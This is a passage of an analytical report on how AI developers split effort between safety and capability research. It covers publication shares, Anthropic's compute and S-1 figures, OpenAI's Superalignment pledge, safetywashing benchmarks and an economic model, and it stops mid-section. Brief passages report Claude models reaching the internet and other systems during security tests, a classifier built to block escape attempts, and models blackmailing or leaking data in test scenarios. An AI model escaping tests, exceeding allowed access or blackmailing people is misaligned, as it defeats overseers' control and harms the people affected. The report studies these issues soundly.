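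Even where companies have strong incentives to do research, the research they do may not be what society needs. A company benefits from evaluations it can show to regulators, but it benefits less from tests its own models might fail. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should support evaluation work no matter how much of it companies do.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure how the share of safety research has changed at the same three companies. Finke gave a language model the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and asked it whether each was about safety. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

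Finke warns that the three collections are not alike, because adding a paper to an index is different from posting on a company's website, and OpenAI seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. The samples are also small, and the uncertainty ranges for the companies overlap or nearly do.

Readers of the post also pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment site, which the count left out. The apparent decline at Anthropic may not be real and would need checking against a fuller collection. Readers noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on scientific applications of AI, which lowers its safety share but isn't evidence about its work on language models. The results don't support a ranking of the three companies.

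### Why companies and universities might differ

Strauss and colleagues attribute the difference to commercial incentives and to a school of thought in which the model itself could cause a catastrophe. Commercial incentives would explain the companies' work on accuracy, and the concern about catastrophe might explain some of the interest in interpretability, but they didn't test either explanation. Other possible causes are differences in computing power, access to data, publication policies, hiring and funding. The evidence for these is mostly correlational too.

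Companies have far more computing power than universities. Eastwood, in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, summarises a 2023 analysis in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who found that companies' models were on average 29 times as large as universities', and that industry produced the largest model of the year 96 percent of the time. In 2021, American government agencies other than the Department of Defense provided $1.5 billion for academic AI research, as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

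This limits what universities can study. Thompson notes, for example, that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model for comparison, which takes resources. But a lack of compute poorly explains why companies neglect some topics. Many tests for bias need only a finished model, and the company that owns the model can run them more easily than anyone else.

The evidence on compute is correlational, because companies gained chips, staff and data during the same years. Researchers could test for a causal effect by giving computing time to randomly chosen university groups and comparing their later topics with those of groups that were not chosen. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American pilot programme that Semafor mentions as a way to give researchers more compute, could run such a study if it awarded some places by lottery.

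*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and instead judge the quality of research, keep it reproducible and act as a counterweight to private interests. This would be a sensible division of labour if universities could examine the systems that companies sell, but they often can't.

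Companies can see how people use their models, which safety incidents occur and what data went into fine-tuning (further training for particular behaviour). According to Strauss and colleagues, outsiders rely mainly on databases of reported incidents, old or heavily aggregated chat records and their own tests of public models. When universities get access through a partnership, the company must often approve what they publish.

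Lack of access to data explains why universities publish little about harms in use, but companies have that access and publish even less. Strauss and colleagues think the reason is legal and commercial risk, since detailed records could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. This is plausible, but their evidence is descriptive. A better test would be whether research on these harms increased after a company or government opened up the data.

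They propose giving approved academics limited samples of usage data, showing accredited auditors more under confidentiality agreements, and letting regulators demand the rest. In return, companies would get some protection from liability. The proposal is modelled on American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits when they do so in good faith. However, people harmed by a product might find it harder to get compensation if a company could share the evidence without the usual legal consequences.

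Comparing companies and universities by their publications can be misleading because companies don't publish all their research. Delaney and colleagues write that a company might keep safety research private for several reasons, including that a method that also makes models more capable could help competitors and that details of defences could help attackers. Capability research is often even more sensitive, so companies' published output may exaggerate the share of their effort that goes to safety.

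For example, suppose a company completes 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects. If it publishes 80 of the safety projects and 420 of the capability projects, safety makes up 16 percent of its papers but only 10 percent of its projects. Secrecy alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between companies and universities in Strauss and colleagues' data. Research into harms in use could instead make up a smaller share of a company's papers than of its projects, because the company has legal reasons to hide it.

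Strauss and colleagues found signs that publications fell generally between 2023 and 2024, and especially steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may have held papers back for competitive reasons. But DeepMind also merged with another Google research group in 2023 and took on product work on the Gemini models, so its researchers may also have had less time to write papers. The fall is consistent with tighter publication limits, but it is unclear how much of it they caused.

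Hiring has moved many researchers from universities to companies. At the time of the *Science* analysis, about 70 percent of people with a doctorate in AI took jobs in industry, up from 20 percent two decades earlier. Industry hiring had risen eightfold since 2006, while the number of university research faculty had stayed about the same. Eastwood reports Ahmed's concern that the shift leaves fewer people to train the next generation.

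These numbers show that researchers moved, but not that moving changed what they studied. People who already prefer capability research may be more likely to join companies. Separating the two explanations would require comparing researchers' work before and after they changed jobs, ideally alongside that of similar researchers who stayed.

Hiring could also make companies more responsible. *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) links the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 companies to job advertisements, publications and patents. Ahmed and Jia argue that competition for AI scientists, who tend to support responsible practices, pushes companies to adopt such principles. They describe the effect as causal, but it is an effect on public commitments, which may or may not lead to more responsibility research.

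Corporate funding could make companies and universities look more alike than they otherwise would, because a university researcher with a company grant still counts as academic even if the grant influenced their choice of topic. Ahmed and colleagues discuss earlier research on corporate funding but don't test its effect. A correlation between funding and topics would be hard to interpret, because companies are likely to fund researchers who already work on topics that interest them.

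Companies can also influence academic research without paying for it. According to the *Science* analysis, 91 percent of leading benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress, came from industry. A university group that wants its results noticed has reason to work on whatever those benchmarks measure. This influence is plausible, but the available data can't separate it from researchers' own interests either.

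### Smaller output, larger influence

The companies lead the universities in safety research by share of papers and by citations, but not by number of papers. Applying Strauss and colleagues' percentages to their totals gives about 240 safety and reliability papers for the five companies and 430 for the six universities. Google DeepMind published more of these papers than any single university in the study.

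The three-conference classification shows a similar pattern. Google DeepMind led only 42 of about 2,300 safety papers but had some link to 107 of them. OpenAI had links to 74 and Anthropic to 51. Company researchers often contribute to papers that others lead, so counts of lead authors understate their influence.

Ahmed and colleagues' main result is consistent with this, because leading companies can publish relatively little about the social effects of AI while producing the most-cited research on alignment and testing. The comparison with universities is weaker evidence of how much safety work companies do in total, because the four-point difference in safety's share is small enough that publication policies could explain it. The pattern of topics is better supported, although it also comes only from published work. This pattern means that a company could increase the share of its research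 devoted to responsibility by doing more alignment work, without doing more on fairness or on the harms its products cause in use.

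## Money, staff and compute inside AI companies and among outside funders

Companies keep some of their research private, so inputs such as staff and chips measure their research effort more directly than papers do. But outsiders mostly have to rely on the few figures that companies themselves provide. Inputs also don't measure quality, since a wasteful experiment on a thousand chips counts as more effort than a clever one on ten.

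### Anthropic's 6 percent

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute, the most specific figure from any frontier developer. The estimate covers the week of 13 to 20 July, according to *אנתרופיק מציגה* in the Israeli business publication Globes. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that the company calls the figure conservative because it counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally.

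This counting rule could greatly affect safety's measured share. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of the research compute served both purposes equally. Splitting that compute evenly would raise safety's share from 6 to 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would raise it to 16 percent. Anthropic's rule still seems to count more work as safety than Dean and Larsen's, which classifies any project that improves capability as capability work.

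A week is also a short time to measure, because one large training run can occupy many of a company's chips for weeks. If a company uses 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for capability, cutting capability compute by 30 units raises safety's share to 8.6 percent without any additional safety work. The week Anthropic measured came before the pauses in training it announced at the end of August, so the 6 percent doesn't reflect them. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together.

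News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni and Globes report it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as AI-led research's share of all research compute. The first reading is more likely, since two outlets gave it independently of the later EconoTimes article.

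On that reading, AI-led research used at most half of the research compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would have used more than 6 percent of the total. If AI-led research used a quarter, only 4 percent of the compute for the remaining research went to safety. AI agents may be especially suited to some safety tasks, such as testing a model on thousands of prompts, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether that explains the difference.

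### What is left after serving customers

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts in a registration statement, or S-1, which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware used it to estimate where the money for compute went.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
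| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Paying customers thus accounted for at most 44 percent of the spending in the first half of 2025 and 27 percent a year later. Spending on customers more than doubled over that year, but spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Gan gives a range of 27 to 38 percent for the customer share based on the same filing, and the upper figure seems to be for all of 2025.

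The last row includes safety research and Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, which may have nothing to do with research, so not all of it is capability research. Some of the money probably pays for idle chips, because Anthropic records the expense when capacity becomes available to it, whether or not it has work for the chips. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* also lists data centre rent and energy bills among the costs.

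Dean and Larsen illustrate the problem with an invented developer that uses 21 percent of its compute to serve customers. Of the other 79 percentage points, 64 go to capability research, 4 to research that doesn't improve capabilities, and 4 to classifiers that detect misuse, while 7 are idle. Treating all 79 as capability research would overstate its share by almost a quarter. It would also leave out about a tenth of the customer compute, which produces conversations the developer later uses for training, but this error is smaller and in the other direction.

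Anthropic's two disclosures together imply that it spent roughly $360 million on safety compute in the half-year, which is 6 percent of $5.93 billion and 4 percent of all its spending on compute. This estimate assumes that one week in July was typical of the six months before it and that all internal use was research, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It is close to the 5 percent starting allocation in Gan's model.

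The rental cost of these chips understates what the company gives up by using them for safety. Anthropic reports that customers want more compute than it can supply, so chips used for any kind of research could be earning money instead. In the first half of 2026, it took in almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. The next dollar spent might bring in less than that average, but probably still more than a dollar. Cash is less of a constraint than compute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the filing, puts the company's cash at $131 billion.

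According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, OpenAI has not published comparable accounts and has postponed its stock market listing to 2027, so outsiders have to estimate. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

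The institute's analysts estimate that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to running models for users. The users' share was a little under 30 percent, similar to that of Anthropic's paying customers in 2026. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of released models. This breakdown doesn't separate safety from capability, so there is no OpenAI figure to compare with Anthropic's 6 percent.

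### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

The last three words fixed the amount at its 2023 level. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of its current stock will be 1.25 percent of its stock in four years. OpenAI could therefore have kept the promise while safety's share of its compute fell steadily. It was also unclear whether the team would get a fifth of the chips throughout the four years or a fixed quantity of computing time spread over them.

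The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get compute. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to 20 percent. These sources were anonymous, but their account fits Leike's.

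In October 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. Breaking up a team doesn't necessarily end its research, and safety researchers may have more influence when they work with the people who train the models. But the effort becomes harder to measure, because there is no longer a separate budget or staff list to compare with the promise.

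More recently, OpenAI has written that it is working to scale safety measures alongside capabilities, and that it can't assume safety will keep pace. The first statement is much harder to check than a percentage. Even the percentage was of limited use, because OpenAI didn't specify how it would report progress or who would verify it.

### What moved after the incidents of 2026

The clearest recent example of a developer moving staff is Anthropic's response to three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security tests. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company redirected about 150 product engineers to security. Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts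 to escape a test.

These engineers came from product work, so the move didn't directly reduce capability research. It didn't necessarily increase safety research either, because much security work applies known protections to a company's own systems. The move may still have prevented more harm than the same number of researchers would have.

A move like this would hardly show up in the accounts. Even at an assumed $1 million each per year, 150 engineers would cost less than 1 percent of what Anthropic spends on compute. Spending is therefore a poor measure of safety work that relies on people.

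Anthropic also paused some training, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports, and OpenAI had paused some of its model work. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* adds that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. A pause frees compute from one capability project, but the company can then use it for safety, for customers or for another capability project. The available accounts don't show which of these happened.

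Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such decisions as pacing within a company, meaning that safety takes priority when it conflicts with speed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc slowdowns. He also thought companies still lacked serious preventative controls. His criticism also applies to the staff moves, since a company that reassigns 150 engineers after an incident can quietly send them back a few months later.

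### Outside funders and the number of safety researchers

Governments and philanthropists spend far less than the companies do. The British government committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months.

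In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on compute and infrastructure. Open Philanthropy's $40 million programme would have covered less than one day of that spending, and the British commitment less than three. Anthropic's spending on safety compute is a fairer comparison, and a rough estimate puts it at $360 million for six months, nine times the size of the Open Philanthropy programme. Frontier developers may well be the largest funders of both safety and capability research.

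These sums are too old and incomplete to add up to a world total. Nobody keeps a full register of grants, many grants last several years, and funders define safety differently. For example, a general science grant for fairness or privacy research may not appear in a list of safety funding.

Outside grants also differ from company spending in what they pay for. They go mostly to salaries, and they can support topics that companies have little reason to study, such as model organisms and multi-agent safety, which Delaney and colleagues expected to remain neglected. Epoch AI's figures suggest that plenty of chips exist outside the leading developers, so the price of those chips and the lack of access to unreleased models limit outside researchers more than chip supply does.

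Headcounts are no more certain. Stephen McAleese, who compiles lists of safety organisations and estimates the size of each, estimated that the field had about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in other roles, such as policy, in 2025. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. Some of the team sizes are guesses, and the method can miss academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation.

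The estimate of 600 is best read as a count of specialists. The conference papers suggest that it misses many people who work on safety, because most of the growth in safety papers came from authors with no detectable link to the organisations it covers. Far more people probably work on safety for part of the year, and nobody has a good estimate of how much time they spend on it.

Headcounts will also become less informative as AI systems do more of the research. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A team of ten people directing thousands of agents may do more than a team of fifty without them. If capability teams make better use of agents than safety teams, effort could shift toward capability work even if staff numbers stay the same.

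### What a usable disclosure would contain

According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), Anthropic chose compute as one of its three public measures partly because compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check these measures.

Dean and Larsen set out a more detailed scheme. The company would log the chip-hours of every job, along with who started it, which code and data it used, and whether its output later fed into training. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, its methods and its estimated error rate, and an independent auditor would check them.

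The company would also describe about 30 projects that it had labelled as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. This check would usually catch large-scale mislabelling but often miss small amounts. If a tenth of the compute under that label really went to capability research, the sample would miss all of it about 4 percent of the time, rising to more than half the time if the share was 2 percent.

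Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify a slowdown, which is easier than measuring safety research. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be tolerable when measuring capability research, which uses most of their hypothetical developer's compute. But it would be larger than Anthropic's entire safety effort, which is roughly 4 percent.

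To show how a company divides its effort between capability and responsibility work, a disclosure would need at least the following:

- chip-hours for customers, misuse monitoring, capability research, safety research, other internal use and idle capacity, so that readers can choose their own denominator
- a separate line for work that advances both safety and capability, instead of a rule that assigns it all to one side
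- figures for every month or quarter, since a company could otherwise pick a favourable week
- staff time and salaries as well as compute, with fairness and privacy research listed separately from safety
- the share of each kind of research that AI systems carry out, and how much human time goes into directing and checking them
- the auditor's estimate of the error, and any disagreements with the company that remain unresolved

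Companies will object that some of this is commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence a company can withhold for that reason. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data and staff and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

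That is a reasonable argument for hiding how a training method works, but a much weaker one for hiding the totals in the list above. A rival would learn little about building a better model from knowing that safety used 6 percent of research compute rather than 9. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish such totals where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later moving the figures into financial disclosures, where executives would face real liability for getting them wrong.

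## When safety work also advances capability

A company can report what share of its research compute goes to work it labels as safety research, but the label doesn't show what effects the work has. Many projects make AI systems both safer and more capable, and the added capability can create more risk than the added safety removes.

### Two numbers for each project

We can score each project separately on its effects on safety and capability, instead of sorting it into one category or the other. A filter that blocks requests for bomb-making instructions improves safety and adds nothing to capability. A training recipe that improves a model's mathematics may add capability without improving safety. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, improved on both measures.

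Capability affects risk partly because customers adopt a more useful system faster. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use an AI system to check prescriptions, and at each one the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a serious accident, so the expected number of accidents is one a year. A research project then cuts the chance at each hospital by 20 percent. It also makes the system more useful, so hospitals adopt it sooner and 1,500 use it the following year. The expected number of accidents rises to 1.2, even though the system is now safer at every hospital that already had it.

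In general, a project that cuts the risk per user by a fraction *s* and increases the number of users by a fraction *c* multiplies total risk by (1 − *s*)(1 + *c*). In the example, that is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Total risk falls only if *c* is below *s*/(1 − *s*), which is 25 percent here. A project that halved the risk per user would lower total risk only if use less than doubled.

A higher total risk doesn't necessarily make society worse off, because the 500 extra hospitals may catch enough dangerous prescriptions to outweigh the added accidents. If those hospitals would have adopted the system a year later anyway, the project only brings their accidents forward, though it also leaves researchers less time to find a better fix.

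### Improving safety relative to capability

Differential technological development, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In AI, it could mean finding reliable ways to detect deception before anyone builds models that are good at deceiving.

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a test for safety methods. Researchers should measure how much their method advances a safety goal, then how much it affects general capability, using indicators such as image recognition accuracy or video game scores. The method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capability. More cautious researchers can aim for methods that don't improve capability at all.

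For example, anomaly detection means spotting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, so a researcher can raise the safety score just by improving accuracy. Work of that kind would fail the test, but some methods pass because they improve detection with almost no change in accuracy.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that safety researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to work on and can leave capability to the rest of the field. This is a good answer for a university group, but a weaker one for a frontier developer, because frontier developers are a large part of the rest of the field.

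The test also measures only the model, not how people use it. Failures in rare situations may be enough to keep a self-driving car off the roads. Fixing them might barely change the car's average driving, so a project to do this would pass the test, yet it could put a million cars on the road. A project that fails the test can still lower total risk if it makes each use much safer and adoption grows only a little.

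### How far safety benchmarks follow capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika's test needs safety metrics that don't simply rise with capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common benchmarks meet this condition. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent of their earlier argument.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum, the capability score, captured 71 percent of the variation across the tests.

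They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100 percent if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models scored as safer.

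| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
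| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were highly correlated with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its better scores on those benchmarks as safety progress, which the researchers call safetywashing.

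The choice of metric matters as much as the topic. Calibration had a 20 percent correlation with capability when measured by RMS error, but 96 percent when measured by the Brier score, which adds a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. A model that is 70 percent confident and right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 95 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time. But the extra term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better Brier score.

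These correlations compare models, so they don't show that a project that improves TruthfulQA scores also improves capability. They suggest that the scores would have risen anyway as models got stronger, which makes the project's own contribution smaller or shorter-lived. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve by default.

Another possible explanation is that the developers of the strongest models also do the most safety training. This can't explain everything, because TruthfulQA had a correlation of 70 percent even among base models, which have not been tuned for chat. Rank correlations also don't show how much safer the stronger models are. Ren and colleagues sometimes report a "slope" for this, but a commenter on their forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, pointed out that it is missing from their methods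 section.

Later studies support part of the result. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same safety topic, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative.

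Their clearest example is accuracy on BBQ, a bias test that is often the only one companies report when they release a model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy was more closely correlated with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, so a company could report progress on fairness after improving only its model's reasoning.

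Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tend to rank models similarly, whatever their topic. Some of the correlation between safety and capability may therefore come from the format of the tests.

Results for AI agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions, are less consistent. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), models that scored higher on two standard knowledge tests completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general capability and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions.

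Small samples make such numbers unstable. In Wang and colleagues' data, the correlation between one knowledge test and the ability to recognise harmless behaviour fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with twenty. Similar caution applies to the exact percentages from Ren and colleagues' 26 models.

A single score may also not be enough to measure safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that most benchmarks weakly related to capability were also weakly related to one another, except for the three jailbreak benchmarks, which were more closely related. Making a model harder to jailbreak may therefore not make it less sycophantic.

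### The dispute over human feedback

Training on human feedback is the most important disputed case because it was the most common topic among the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues found. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it makes chatbots less likely to give offensive or insensitive replies. InstructGPT, which was trained this way, also invented fewer facts than its predecessor. Defenders add that a powerful system could do great harm by following a badly worded request literally, as in the story of King Midas. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from alignment, which is how easily people can direct it.

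Critics say human feedback mainly made models easier to sell. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences about summaries and computer code makes models more capable in general. Ren and colleagues describe a similar argument, that "alignment" has come to mean "business alignment" with what paying customers want. Ren and colleagues distrust verbal arguments on both sides and rely on benchmarks, where human preference scores rose with capability in almost the same way as other capability scores.

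But a high correlation may only show that these benchmarks are bad at measuring how easily people can direct a model. Ren and colleagues accept that if rare, safety-critical failures persist in stronger models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. People also preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model over a hundred times as large, so their preferences don't depend only on scale. That result helps the critics too, because human feedback produced a large commercial gain with little computing power.

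The category also includes work with very different spillovers. One example is debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two copies of an AI system argue and a person judges which is right. Debate is still too undeveloped to improve current products.

Human feedback made chatbots safer in some measurable ways and also more useful, so the evidence supports both sides' main claims. Whether it lowered total risk depends on how much it sped up the adoption of chatbots and the development of stronger models, which none of these studies measured.

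### When capability helps safety research

Capability can also make safety research more productive. For example, training on large amounts of unlabelled data made models more accurate and improved some measures of robustness. More directly, AI systems can now do some of the safety research themselves.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures:

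- sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes)
- power-seeking, deception and reward hacking
- hallucination (making claims that a source doesn't support) and concealing uncertainty
- social bias and privacy violations

For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the model had closed on each of three to five safety benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean, so closing 40 percent on one benchmark and 10 percent on another would count as 20 percent, and a single benchmark with no improvement would make the overall score zero. The agents could not copy answers from stronger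 models or use the test questions.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to suggest methods. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150.

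The comparison was unequal, and Chen and colleagues treat it as such. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The scoring rule probably widened the gap, because an idea that helped on all but one benchmark still scored zero. People at frontier developers with more time and resources might also have done better. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

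The study also rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but it did not reject methods that increased them. A method that increased those scores could therefore succeed in this study but fail Hendrycks and Mazeika's test.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure, but many safety problems are harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was still unsafe. In the hospital example, *s* would be zero, but *c* would still be positive because customers would trust the system more.

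The agents' work depended on a very capable model, which lends some support to the claim that safety researchers need advanced systems. But similar agents can also work on capability, where Chen and colleagues think feedback may be easier to get. AI helps safety overall only if it speeds up safety research enough to keep up with the new risks that faster capability research creates.

### When a larger safety share lowers risk

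A company could raise safety's share of its research compute from 6 to 10 percent by relabelling its human feedback team, without changing the work or the risk. Ren and colleagues give several reasons why capability work is labelled as safety: it comes from a team known for safety, the company wants to look responsible, or the researchers want a grant. A target for the safety share would strengthen these incentives.

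If the company instead spends the extra compute on a weakness that would have disappeared in its next, larger model anyway, any drop in risk is temporary. The drop is more likely to last if the compute goes to problems that persist or worsen as models grow, such as sycophancy and dangerous knowledge. Even then, total risk falls only if wider use and faster capability progress don't cancel the reduction.

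Risk can also change while the share stays at 6 percent. Better AI agents might let the safety team solve more problems with the same compute, or let the capability teams create new problems faster.

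## Why private returns can differ from social returns

A safety project can lower total risk and still lose money for the company that pays for it. Developers weigh projects by their own gains, so they take a benefit to outsiders into account only if customers, courts or employees reward it. The most profitable division of effort for a developer can therefore differ from the one that serves society best.

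### The planner's condition and the developer's

Suppose a planner divides a fixed amount of research effort, *R*, into effort on capability research, *c*, and effort on responsibility work, *s*, so that *c* + *s* = *R*. The planner wants to maximize welfare, *W*(*c*, *s*), which is the total benefit to society, net of harm.

By Pigou's condition, the last unit of effort must add the same amount to welfare in either use, so

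∂*W*/∂*c* = ∂*W*/∂*s*

The left side is the marginal social return to capability research, and the right side is the marginal social return to responsibility work. The condition holds whenever the best division includes some of both kinds of work.

A developer keeps only part of each return. If it keeps a share *k*<sub>c</sub> of the return to capability research and *k*<sub>s</sub> of the return to responsibility work, its most profitable division satisfies

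*k*<sub>c</sub> × ∂*W*/∂*c* = *k*<sub>s</sub> × ∂*W*/∂*s*

The two conditions agree when *k*<sub>c</sub> equals *k*<sub>s</sub>, even if both are small. A company that keeps a tenth of the value of everything it discovers will probably do too little research in total, but it will divide that research as the planner would. If *k*<sub>c</sub> is four times *k*<sub>s</sub>, the company stops adding responsibility work when the last unit of it is still worth four times as much to society as the last unit of capability research. A share can exceed 100 percent if a company profits from research that leaves others worse off.

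### How the same share can be about right or far too low

For example, suppose *R* is 100, the social value of research is 10√*c* + 5√*s*, and its value to the developer is 4√*c* + 0.5√*s*. The square roots make returns diminish, so doubling the value of either kind of work takes four times the effort. The developer keeps 40 percent of the value of capability research and 10 percent of the value of responsibility work.

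For the planner, one more unit of *c* adds about 5/√*c* and one more unit of *s* adds about 2.5/√*s*. These are equal when *c* is four times *s*, so the planner puts 20 percent of the effort into responsibility work. For the developer, the corresponding gains are 2/√*c* and 0.25/√*s*, which are equal when *c* is 64 times *s*. The developer therefore puts only about 1.5 percent of the effort into responsibility work, and society gets about 6 percent less value than under the planner's division.

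Now keep the developer's own values as they are and change only the social coefficient on *s*:

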